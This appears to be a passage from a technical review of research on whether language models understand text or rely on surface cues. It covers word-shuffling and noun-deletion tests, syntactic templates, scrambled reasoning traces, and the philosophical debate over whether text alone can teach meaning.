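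Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers. The researchers kept only the pairs where every label matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem, which left 168 in MNLI style, 148 without cues, and 52 that match sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles. The first two sets differed in their cues, as planned. The classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs correctly and 41.9% of the cue-free ones, and 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contained a negation, compared with none of the cue-free ones.

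The table gives retention on the two styles.

| Model | MNLI style, nouns deleted | Cue-free, nouns deleted | MNLI style, only nouns and verbs kept | Cue-free, only nouns and verbs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
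| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs. The models can't have memorised these items, so memorisation can't explain the pattern. Within the MNLI-style pairs, removing nouns lowered accuracy on the easy ones by 11 to 28 points less than on the hard ones, and this now held for GPT-4o, Mistral and Grok as well.

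With 148 items, the sampling error is about ±12 points of retention, and four of the eight gaps measured with nouns removed are smaller than that. The agreement among the models is stronger evidence, though weaker than eight separate experiments would provide, because all of them answered the same few hundred pairs. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, and if they put more of their content into nouns and verbs, that alone would make their retention fall more when nouns are removed and less when only nouns and verbs are kept.

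Hypotheses written by language models contain cues of their own. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had three models rewrite part of SNLI using the instructions given to its crowd workers. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. More than 10,000 of the training hypotheses GPT-4 wrote describe people "swimming in a pool". The pairs called cue-free lack MNLI's best-known cues, but they may therefore contain others that a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses would have trouble detecting. Such a cue could help the tested models only if they had learned to link it with a label.

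Most pairs had a label from only one volunteer. The fourteen volunteers spent a median of 21 seconds on each item, and none was a native speaker of English. A wrong label stays in the set only if the volunteer and the model that wrote the pair made the same mistake, so this is less of a concern than it would otherwise be. On the 32 items with several labels, agreement was good (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.82). The filter makes the set easier because it discards the pairs that people found doubtful.

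On unaltered text, the models correctly labelled 98% to 100% of the MNLI-style pairs and 93% to 98% of the cue-free pairs. They can evidently draw the inference without the usual cues, so their stability on MNLI with words removed does not show that they fail to understand the intact sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis likewise conclude that understanding the pairs is enough for a high MNLI score, but that much of the benchmark doesn't require it.

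### Answering from background knowledge

A model can also answer correctly from damaged evidence because it learned the answer in training. BioASQ is a yearly contest in biomedical question answering, and in one of its tasks systems answer questions from snippets of research papers (*From Voting to Agent Collaboration*, 2026). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis altered the snippets for 1,519 of its yes/no questions and left the questions intact. A classifier given only the questions was right 64.5% of the time on the recent test sets, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer (64.9%), so the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers.

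As the evidence got worse, most models answered "yes" more often. The researchers therefore used AUC, the probability that a question whose answer is yes gets a higher "yes" score than a question whose answer is no. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows what share of the AUC above 0.5 remained, as a range across five models.

| What remained | MNLI | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis or question only | 26–51% | 64–89% |
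| Everything except nouns | 55–79% | 88–98% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 38–47% | 83–96% |

The top row is the fairest comparison, since both datasets lose all their evidence and keep the full statement or question. In the other rows, the MNLI hypothesis is damaged but the BioASQ question is intact, which favours BioASQ. GPT-4o kept 89% with no snippets, probably by drawing on biomedical knowledge from pretraining. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. The models do not ignore the snippets, though, since *From Voting to Agent Collaboration* reports that reordering the same snippets can change the answers.

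Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested only English data and used one prompt wording per task, and another wording could change the absolute figures. They searched OLMo 2's pretraining data because an index for OLMo 3 was not yet available. They ran only about half of the 19 tests on the models hosted on providers' servers, using a sample of 2,000 MNLI items. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, so the results don't show whether reasoning models in general keep as much of their accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI.

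## Sentence structure as a surface cue in large language models

The surface cues described so far have mostly been words, such as a negation or the words that two sentences share. Grammar can be a surface cue too. If questions about places nearly always take the same form in the training data, a model can learn to recognise the form and answer from that. Shuffling the words leaves the word cues in place, but a classifier that reacts to the change in order may still be relying on grammatical form rather than meaning.

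In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) examined whether large language models rely on sentence structure as a surface cue. They call a frequent sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" and "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" share the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. The nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template, and a model still answered "France".

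### Varying grammar, subject and meaning separately

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 sentences built from Wikipedia facts. Each fact links two things, such as Paris and France, and the model had to supply the second, so the task was fact recall rather than classification. Each kind of fact (a place's country, a work's genre, a person's occupation) had its own sentence template.

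They then tested the models on five versions of each template. These are the versions for countries:

| Version | Text the model had to complete | Grammar kept? | Meaning kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | yes | yes |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | yes | yes |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | yes | no |
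| Disfluent (random words) | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | yes | no |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | no | yes |

To vary the subject area, they also put each pair into a template for another kind of fact, so that Paris might appear in a sentence built like those about genres. The table gives the share of correct answers with the fact's own template and with another.

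| Version | 1 billion parameters: own / other | 7 billion: own / other | 13 billion: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonym | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonym | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

The synonym scores show that the models had not just memorised the wording. The antonym scores are as high, although those sentences are supposed to negate the link. Switching to another template lowered scores by 37 to 54 points in the first three rows. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models tied each template to a subject area and that this association can override what the words mean.

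The disfluent row doesn't fit that conclusion well. Those sentences keep the same parts of speech in the same order, yet accuracy was very low and no better with the fact's own template than with another. The models must have needed something besides the sequence. The antonym version keeps the small words "is", "to", "a" and "with", while the disfluent one replaces most of them, so the models may have learned a frame of common words. The antonym is also a poor opposite, since lacking a detachment from something is much like being attached to it. Zewe, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that the models often answered correctly even when a question was complete nonsense, but with random words they were right at most about a quarter of the time.

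A bigger problem is that the template was a legitimate clue. The researchers deliberately worded every sentence as a neutral association so that the words would not hint at the subject area, and only the template indicated which association to name. When a sentence about Catalonia used the template for "what kind of thing is this", the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province". The researchers marked this wrong because they expected "Spain", but "province" was a sensible answer given the model's training. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn grammar as a cue from a modest amount of data. It is weaker evidence that grammar overrides meaning, because the words in these sentences carried little meaning that could conflict with the grammar.

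### Instruction templates in two classification tasks

Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this special training, this time on two classification tasks. In Sentiment140, the model labels a tweet as positive, negative or neutral, while E-SNLI contains inference pairs from SNLI. Both are part of FlanV2, a collection that adds a fixed set of instructions to existing datasets. For these tasks, the researchers changed the instruction but not the text to be classified.

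They could not directly tell which templates a model associated with a task, so they inferred this from its answers. A template counted as in-domain for an example if the model labelled the example correctly with the exact wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. They then measured accuracy on the altered versions of both groups. In the table, the in-domain figure comes before the arrow and the cross-domain figure after it.

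| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, tweets | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, tweets | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, tweets | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B, inference | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
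| GPT-4o, inference | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, inference | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |

Shaib and colleagues interpret the drops for OLMo-2 and GPT-4o as signs of reliance on templates. However, some drop was almost guaranteed because they sorted the templates by whether the model succeeded with them. An instruction with unclear wording will probably stay unclear when its words are replaced with synonyms, whatever its grammar. The paraphrases are a useful check because they discard the template, so they should close the gap if grammar caused it. For OLMo-2 on tweets, the gap was 0.35 with paraphrases and 0.37 with synonyms, so most of it must come from something other than grammar.

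The numbers also look fragile. Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores on tweets are all multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests they come from very few examples. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on inference with a nonsensical instruction but only 0.44 with a sensible synonym. The scoring might explain this, since a program searched the model's output for the correct label, and an answer that mentioned all three labels would count as correct.

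Llama-4-Maverick scored about the same on inference with both groups of templates, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorisation of the examples. A competent classifier could produce the same pattern without memorisation, since someone who reads an intact tweet, a garbled question and the words "positive, negative, neutral" can guess what the question was. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a different test, in which they removed nouns from the inference pairs themselves.

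Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models. They also found that a template could affect whether a model refused a request.

### Why a reaction to grammar is not enough

Despite these weaknesses, the fine-tuning experiment changes how to interpret the shuffle tests. A classifier that picks its label from the template alone would fall to about chance accuracy on shuffled sentences, because shuffling destroys the template. Its word-order sensitivity would be close to 1, the opposite of a bag-of-words model's, even though it makes no use of what the sentences mean.

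This could have happened on TREC-6, where shuffling the words changed more of BERT's answers than the LSTM's. BERT may have been using more of each question's meaning, or it may have learned that questions beginning "When did" or "How many" belong to the numeric class. Either would make it sensitive to word order. Changing a question's grammar while keeping its meaning can separate the two explanations, because only a classifier that relies on meaning should keep its label.

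*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly different large language models represent the same 750 sentences internally. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models read intact sentences. It fell only to 0.44 when one model read paraphrases instead, but to 0.22 when one read scrambled sentences, about the same as with plain lists of words (0.21).

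In the first layer, scrambling made little difference and paraphrasing made more, as expected if early layers mostly register which words are present. Deeper in the network, paraphrases moved closer to the originals and scrambled sentences moved further away. This is expected if the models represent the meaning of a whole sentence, though part of the effect of scrambling could come from the text being unusual. The study did not involve classification, so it doesn't show whether a classifier would use this information.

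### Restoring scrambled expressions

Another way to study word order is to ask a model to restore it. Sentences are poorly suited to this test because many have more than one acceptable order. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, therefore built OrderProbe from 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has one conventional order, so a program can check the answer exactly. Four characters have 24 possible orders, so each expression has 23 scrambled versions.

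The twelve models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions without examples or step-by-step reasoning. Someone choosing at random among the 23 other orders would be right about 4% of the time. People who tried a sample of the same inputs did much better:

| Script | People | Average of twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 88.6% | 25.2% |
| Traditional Chinese | 84.1% | 20.3% |
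| Japanese | 72.8% | 19.7% |
| Korean | 46.5% | 5.7% |

The comparison is unfair to the models. In the prompt that Kang and colleagues print for this condition, they ask for the expression's meaning without mentioning that its characters are out of order. When they asked only for the restored expression, recovery rose to 43.5%, though on just 200 inputs. Their step-by-step prompt, which tells the model to reconstruct the order, raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 62% and the average from 21% to 31%. The low headline figures are therefore partly due to the prompt. The models were also tested between October 2025 and January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

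Familiarity accounts for some of the successes. Models restored about 30% of common expressions but 10% of rare ones, and 30.4% of real expressions but 16.8% of invented ones. They also did better when scrambling left neighbouring characters together. Among expressions that a model could explain well in their normal order, recovery was 18% when no neighbouring pair survived, 29% when one did and 40% when two did. Similarly, *UnNatural Language Inference* found that classifiers cope better with permutations that keep more of the original word pairs.

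OrderProbe tests generation, not classification, and a low score on it doesn't show that a model misunderstands sentences whose meaning depends on order. Kang and colleagues removed any expression whose characters could also form a different one, so the four characters are enough to identify each expression. Restoring their order is therefore more like spelling a known word than using word order to work out whether Sam beat John or John beat Sam. A model can explain an expression without restoring its order, much as a classifier can label a film review from its words alone.

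### Answers from shuffled reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working, called a trace, before they answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, three models each wrote ten traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A program then altered the traces and gave them back to the model that had written them, adding the words "Thus, the answer is" to make it answer at once. This restriction matters because two of the models solved 28% and 46% of the problems without a trace when they could write freely.

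| Trace the model received | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| All words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| Word pieces shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Random words | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| None | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

For the random words, the program replaced each word with one drawn according to how often words occurred in the trace. Shuffling whole words cost two of the models nothing, but random words left almost no correct answers. (The study's text gives 2.67% as the highest score with random words, but its table has 3.33% for GPT-OSS-120B.)

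Extracting an answer is much easier than following the reasoning, because the trace usually contains the answer. In the study's sample trace, the correct answer, 70, appears seven times, mostly beside words such as "answer" and "sum". A reader who knew no mathematics could probably find it. The model solved the problem while writing the trace in normal order, before the words were shuffled, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could reason with its words in disorder.

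Masking every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's traces lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%, so in most cases the model could work the answer out from the other numbers. Masking all the digits lowered accuracy to 0%, while masking all the letters raised it to 96.0%. Adding the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer appeared made no difference, which rules out simply picking the most frequent candidate. But 123 was the same false answer for every problem and was unrelated to the rest of the working, so it may have been easy to reject.

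Smaller models seem to rely more than larger ones on the final answer they are given. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct steps for school mathematics problems, followed by a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters got almost none of these problems right, because they repeated the wrong answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a Qwen model with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time.

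How much shuffling lowers a model's score also depends on what the model has to produce. On CodeElo, where the answer is a working program, shuffling the words of the trace cut OLMo-3.1-32B's score from 55.9% to 0.25%. A program is much longer than a numeric answer, and its parts have to be in the right order.

Of the three tests, GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, is the closest to classification. With shuffled traces, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 48%, GPT-OSS-120B 56% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70%, compared with 58%, 71% and 79% with intact traces. The models already scored 36%, 44% and 47% with no trace, so the share of the trace's benefit that survived shuffling is a fairer measure than the raw scores. That share was 55% for OLMo-3.1-32B, 42% for GPT-OSS-120B and 71% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

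A reasoning trace can help a model without being a valid argument. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems whose steps a program can check. Models trained on traces with 10% shuffling answered as accurately as those trained on clean traces, even on problems longer than any in training. However, none of the traces they wrote passed the check. With 30% shuffling, accuracy stayed at 98.6% on problems of lengths seen in training but fell to 27.8% on the longest problems, where models trained on clean traces reached 58.0%.

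## What accuracy on altered text can show about understanding

BERT and many larger models often classify text correctly after it has been shuffled or shortened. Most experiments on such text rely on the argument that these models do not work out what texts mean, because a system that did should fail once the text no longer carries its meaning. This argument works only if the altered text holds too little evidence to settle the label, and a shuffled film review usually holds plenty. A sharp fall in accuracy on shuffled text does not show that a model follows grammar either, because a model can fail on strange text for many reasons.

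### The best possible score from words alone

There is a limit to how well any reader can label texts from their words without the order:

ceiling = Σ p(b) · max p(label | b)

Here b is a bag of words, p(b) is the share of texts with that bag, and the sum runs over all bags. On shuffled text, the best strategy is to give each text the most common label for its bag, because texts with the same bag can't be told apart once their word order is random.

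In a set of ten invented film reviews, five are positive and five are negative. Seven have distinct wordings, each with a word such as "thrilling" or "tedious" that fits the label. Of the other three, two say "Funny, never dull" and are positive, and one says "Dull, never funny" and is negative. These three contain the same words, so a reader who can't see the word order does best by calling them all positive, which is right for two. The highest possible accuracy without word order is therefore (7 + 2)/10, or 90%.

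| Reader | Normal order | Shuffled | Word-order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword counter that knows the usual label for each bag | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Perfect reader | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.2 |

Accuracy on shuffled text does not distinguish these two readers, and on normal text they differ by only one review in ten. Even that difference can disappear, because a person who understood all ten reviews but carelessly misread one would also score 90%. The only review that reliably distinguishes them is "Dull, never funny", which the counter always gets wrong.

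The perfect reader's sensitivity of 0.2 shows how low the score can be without any failure of understanding. Mahowald and colleagues in effect measured how accurate people can be without word order on a different task, in which English speakers picked the doer from unordered words about 89% of the time. They regard their accuracy figures as approximate lower bounds, because real sentences come with helpful context. At 89%, someone who understood all of those clauses in normal order would have a word-order sensitivity of about (100 − 89)/(100 − 50), or 0.22.

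### Estimating the ceiling on GLUE

Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible without word order on a real dataset, because most sentences occur only once. But any system that receives only the words gives a lower bound, including Hessel and Schofield's BERT, which was trained and tested on shuffled text. *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) applied the same idea to search and found that, on two standard collections, BERT ranked documents about as well after training on reordered words as after training on normal text.

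Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, used a program that tries to recover the original word order of shuffled sentences. It starts from a random arrangement, cuts the sentence in three to five places and rearranges the pieces. If the language model GPT-2 gives the new version a higher probability, the program keeps it and tries again. They fine-tuned BERT-base on normal sentences and tested it on normal, random and rebuilt versions of the GLUE validation sets, averaging over 32 random seeds. The figures are accuracy, except for CoLA, which is scored by Matthews correlation × 100.

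| Task | Normal order | Random order | Rebuilt order | Share of the loss that rebuilding recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 76% |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 73% |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 | 75% |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 47% |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 67% |

Whitammer and colleagues report that words alone account for at least 94% of BERT's accuracy on SST-2 and 95% on the inference tasks. Those percentages include the accuracy expected from guessing. Subtracting it lowers the shares to 86% on SST-2, 89% on QNLI and 91% on MNLI.

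The rebuilt scores on these three tasks are within a point of those Hessel and Schofield got by training BERT on shuffled text (86.7, 86.2 and 79.8). Because the two methods are very different, their agreement suggests that these scores are roughly what BERT can achieve from the words without their order. A stronger model might do better, so the true ceilings could be higher.

On CoLA, however, Hessel and Schofield's BERT scored 14.3 without word order, and rebuilding the order raised the score to 39.2. The program that rebuilds the order uses GPT-2's knowledge of English. Some bags of words also have no grammatical order, which reveals that the original sentence was unacceptable. A model given only the words can therefore still use grammar, and the ceiling on its score is that of a reader who may know everything about English except how these particular words were arranged.

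As one would expect, rebuilding a sentence can also reverse who did what. When the program rebuilt a Wikipedia sentence in which Mao's essay furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin, it produced a grammatical sentence in which Marx and Lenin's essay furthered a thesis of Mao's.

### What can keep accuracy high

At least five things can produce high accuracy on altered text, and each calls for its own control.

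| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The task does not need word order | Train and test a classifier on shuffled text | It does nearly as well as a classifier with normal text |
| The model rebuilds the likely order | Sort sentences by how many plausible orders their words allow | Labels survive shuffling mainly where only one order makes sense |
| The model has memorised the items | Write new items after the model's training ends | Altered old items keep their labels much more often than altered new ones |
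| The model answers from background knowledge | Remove the evidence, then supply evidence for the opposite answer | The answer stays the same both times |
| The model relies on a keyword or other cue | Keep the cue in a well-formed text and change the meaning | The label follows the cue |

Training a classifier on shuffled text tests the dataset and provides little evidence about other models. Similarly, a hypothesis-only classifier can reveal a cue without showing that other models use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) directly tests whether models use a cue when they look for the step at which an AI agent went wrong. It moves the cue to another place in the agent's record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because a model can depend on a cue without following it to its new place.

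The same kind of edit works for sentence pairs. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed it in 2022 to test whether models that see both sentences really ignore the premise. Suppose a classifier labels the hypothesis "Nobody is in the street" a contradiction of the premise "Children are playing in the street". If it gives the same label when the premise becomes "The street is completely empty", it has probably reacted to the word "nobody". If the label changes to entailment, that word cannot be the whole explanation, even though a classifier that sees only the hypothesis might have labeled the original pair correctly.

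A partial-input test can also miss a cue that is present. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hides the label of each SNLI pair in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Three combinations of words stand for each label, and neither word identifies the label by itself. A classifier that sees only one sentence therefore learns nothing from the code, while one that sees both can reach 100% accuracy without using any of the English. Word overlap between the two sentences is a natural cue of this type. A hypothesis-only test cannot detect it, but it misled BERT on HANS. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in inference data, reaches the same conclusion about partial-input tests and puts tests that mask, drop or shuffle words in the same group.

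Several of these explanations can also apply to the same item. A model might know a fact, spot a keyword and restore half the sentence. The controls therefore work best as a set. The keyword control matters most for claims about understanding, because it uses intact text that a competent reader should classify correctly.

### Why a collapse is not evidence of understanding

A system can be sensitive to word order without understanding if it relies on sentence templates or memorisation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recall the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", a hypothetical machine that imitates intelligence by looking up its replies in an enormous table. If such a table listed every review with its label, it would classify those reviews perfectly, but its accuracy would fall to chance if their words were shuffled.

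Unfamiliar input can also hide what a model is able to do. The rebuilding program works only from the words, so its output contains no more information about their original order than the random version does. Yet BERT recovered about three quarters of the accuracy it had lost on MNLI when it received the rebuilt sentences. That part of the loss must come from BERT's difficulty with text that does not look like English, rather than from missing information. This agrees with the earlier finding that training on shuffled sentences recovers most of the accuracy an ordinary MNLI classifier loses. On SST-2, rebuilding recovered only about half of the loss, so more of it may reflect information carried by word order.

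Answer bias also lowers accuracy. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs without nouns, although its scores still separated the labels.

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on one occasion. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use this distinction to warn against attributing human abilities to a model too readily, and also against denying an ability because the model lacks it in a recognisably human form or fails a test that people would fail too.

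### How people read scrambled text

Comparisons with people are scarce. The two specialists who labelled scrambled inference pairs differed by twenty points, so their results are a poor benchmark. Studies of ordinary reading give better evidence of how much disorder people tolerate, but none of them had readers assign labels.

In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, swapping neighbouring words did not weaken the response in the language regions of readers' brains, even after seven swaps had turned a twelve-word sentence into "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts". Other readers rated the sentences for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7, giving about 6.3 to intact sentences, 4.2 after one swap and 2.0 after seven.

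A third group tried to restore the sentences with no time limit. Based on the published model estimates, a typical reader succeeded about 85% of the time after one swap, 53% after seven, and 21% when the scrambling separated words that belong together. These rates are probably somewhat too high because the researchers discarded answers of the wrong length, which made up a third of the answers in the hardest condition.

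Mollica and colleagues concluded that people can combine nearby words into meanings without grammatical word order. Four years later, *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* challenged that conclusion with two new kinds of sentence. Backward sentences keep words next to their original neighbours but are hard to put back in order. Nonsense sentences are grammatical but have no plausible meaning. Backward sentences produced about 67% of the normal response in the language network, although they should have produced a full response if combining related neighbours were enough. Nonsense sentences produced about 97%.

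The study also bases its explanation, that readers rebuild mildly scrambled sentences, on a test in which 72 people rearranged words as they appeared one at a time. They could repair local swaps but did much worse with backward sentences. If the explanation is right, people's tolerance of mild scrambling is evidence that they use grammar.

That weakens one inference from the classifier experiments, that any disorder in the words would disrupt a system that grasps syntax. It doesn't show that the classifiers grasp syntax, because the parallel would require them to repair the sentence too, and Chen and colleagues' evidence for that was mixed. Brain activity is also a poor proxy for accuracy, because a brain region can respond fully to text that the person knows is nonsense.

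### Whether text alone can teach meaning

So far "understanding" has meant getting the right label for the right reasons. Some researchers deny that a model like BERT could understand language even if it passed every test above. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

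M ⊆ E × I

Understanding an expression means recovering the communicative intent behind it, the purpose for which the speaker uses it. A model pretrained on text is given only the expressions, so some researchers argue that it has nothing from which to learn how they relate to intents, however much text it is trained on.

Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request, it also failed to help, replying "You're not going to get away with this!"

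Large language models of 2026 would give sensible advice about the bear. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction more than against their definition, because many of these models have also learned from images and from people's reactions to their answers, and Bender and Koller would count both as more than form.

Van Duijn and colleagues sort the replies into three kinds. Piantadosi and Hill hold that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. People understand prime numbers, for example, without ever seeing one. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that words refer to things through a community's history of use, so a person can refer to Peano without having met him, and the words of a model trained on that community's writing may refer to the same things. Pavlick holds that the question is empirical and that researchers should look inside the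 models for the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

Experiments on GPT models give evidence both for and against understanding. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid written out as text. It generalised to new directions, even when they rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which words went with which directions. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a simple cipher depended heavily on how likely the answer was, at 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely ones. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

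### Degrees and mechanisms of understanding

In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (2026), Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish shallow from deep understanding rather than treating understanding as all or nothing. They propose that the brain's language system produces only shallow understanding, built from knowledge of how words are used, and that deep understanding requires passing information on to regions that model places, objects and other people's minds. They cite GPT-2 as a clear example of a system with only shallow understanding.

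Their sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one asks what it claims, which shows that readers can accept a sentence after only shallow processing. Shallow processing may also be enough for people or BERT to decide that a review containing "thrilling" is positive. However, the proposal is a hypothesis about brains, and applying it to language models is an analogy.

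Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding, which they look for in a model's internal mechanisms. A model has conceptual understanding when it has one internal feature for the many ways of mentioning a thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a compact rule that connects them.

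Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its strongest values only for the bridge. When the researchers set its value far above normal, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature influences what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz argue that such mechanisms exist alongside crude heuristics in the same network, so one should ask which of them handles a particular task.

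### What classification evidence can add

Classification experiments cannot settle whether a model can learn meaning from text alone, because a fine-tuned classifier has also been trained on labels. Bender and Koller exempt such systems from their argument. A label like "entailment" marks a semantic relation, so the network might learn some aspects of meaning from the labelled pairs.

Their definition also requires more than sensitivity to word order. They allow that a network might learn from form alone a graph of who did what to whom, but they do not count such a graph as meaning. A classifier that got all of HANS and PAWS right would therefore not contradict their position. Such a result would matter a great deal to Beckmann and Queloz, who ask whether a label came from a structured representation or a shortcut.

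Van Duijn and colleagues separate behavioural evidence (what a model answers), representational evidence (what its activations encode) and mechanistic evidence (what information it uses). They describe mechanistic evidence for linguistic understanding as sparse. The shuffle tests are behavioural, and the probes that find subjects and objects in BERT are representational. Pham and colleagues provide mechanistic evidence by switching off attention heads, but their experiment concerned word matching, not grammar.

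A direct test would use HANS pairs such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". A researcher would find where a fine-tuned classifier encodes the payer in the premise and change only that. If the label switched from non-entailment to entailment, the classifier would be using its encoding of who paid whom. If the label stayed the same, the grammatical information that probes find in the network would not be affecting the label.
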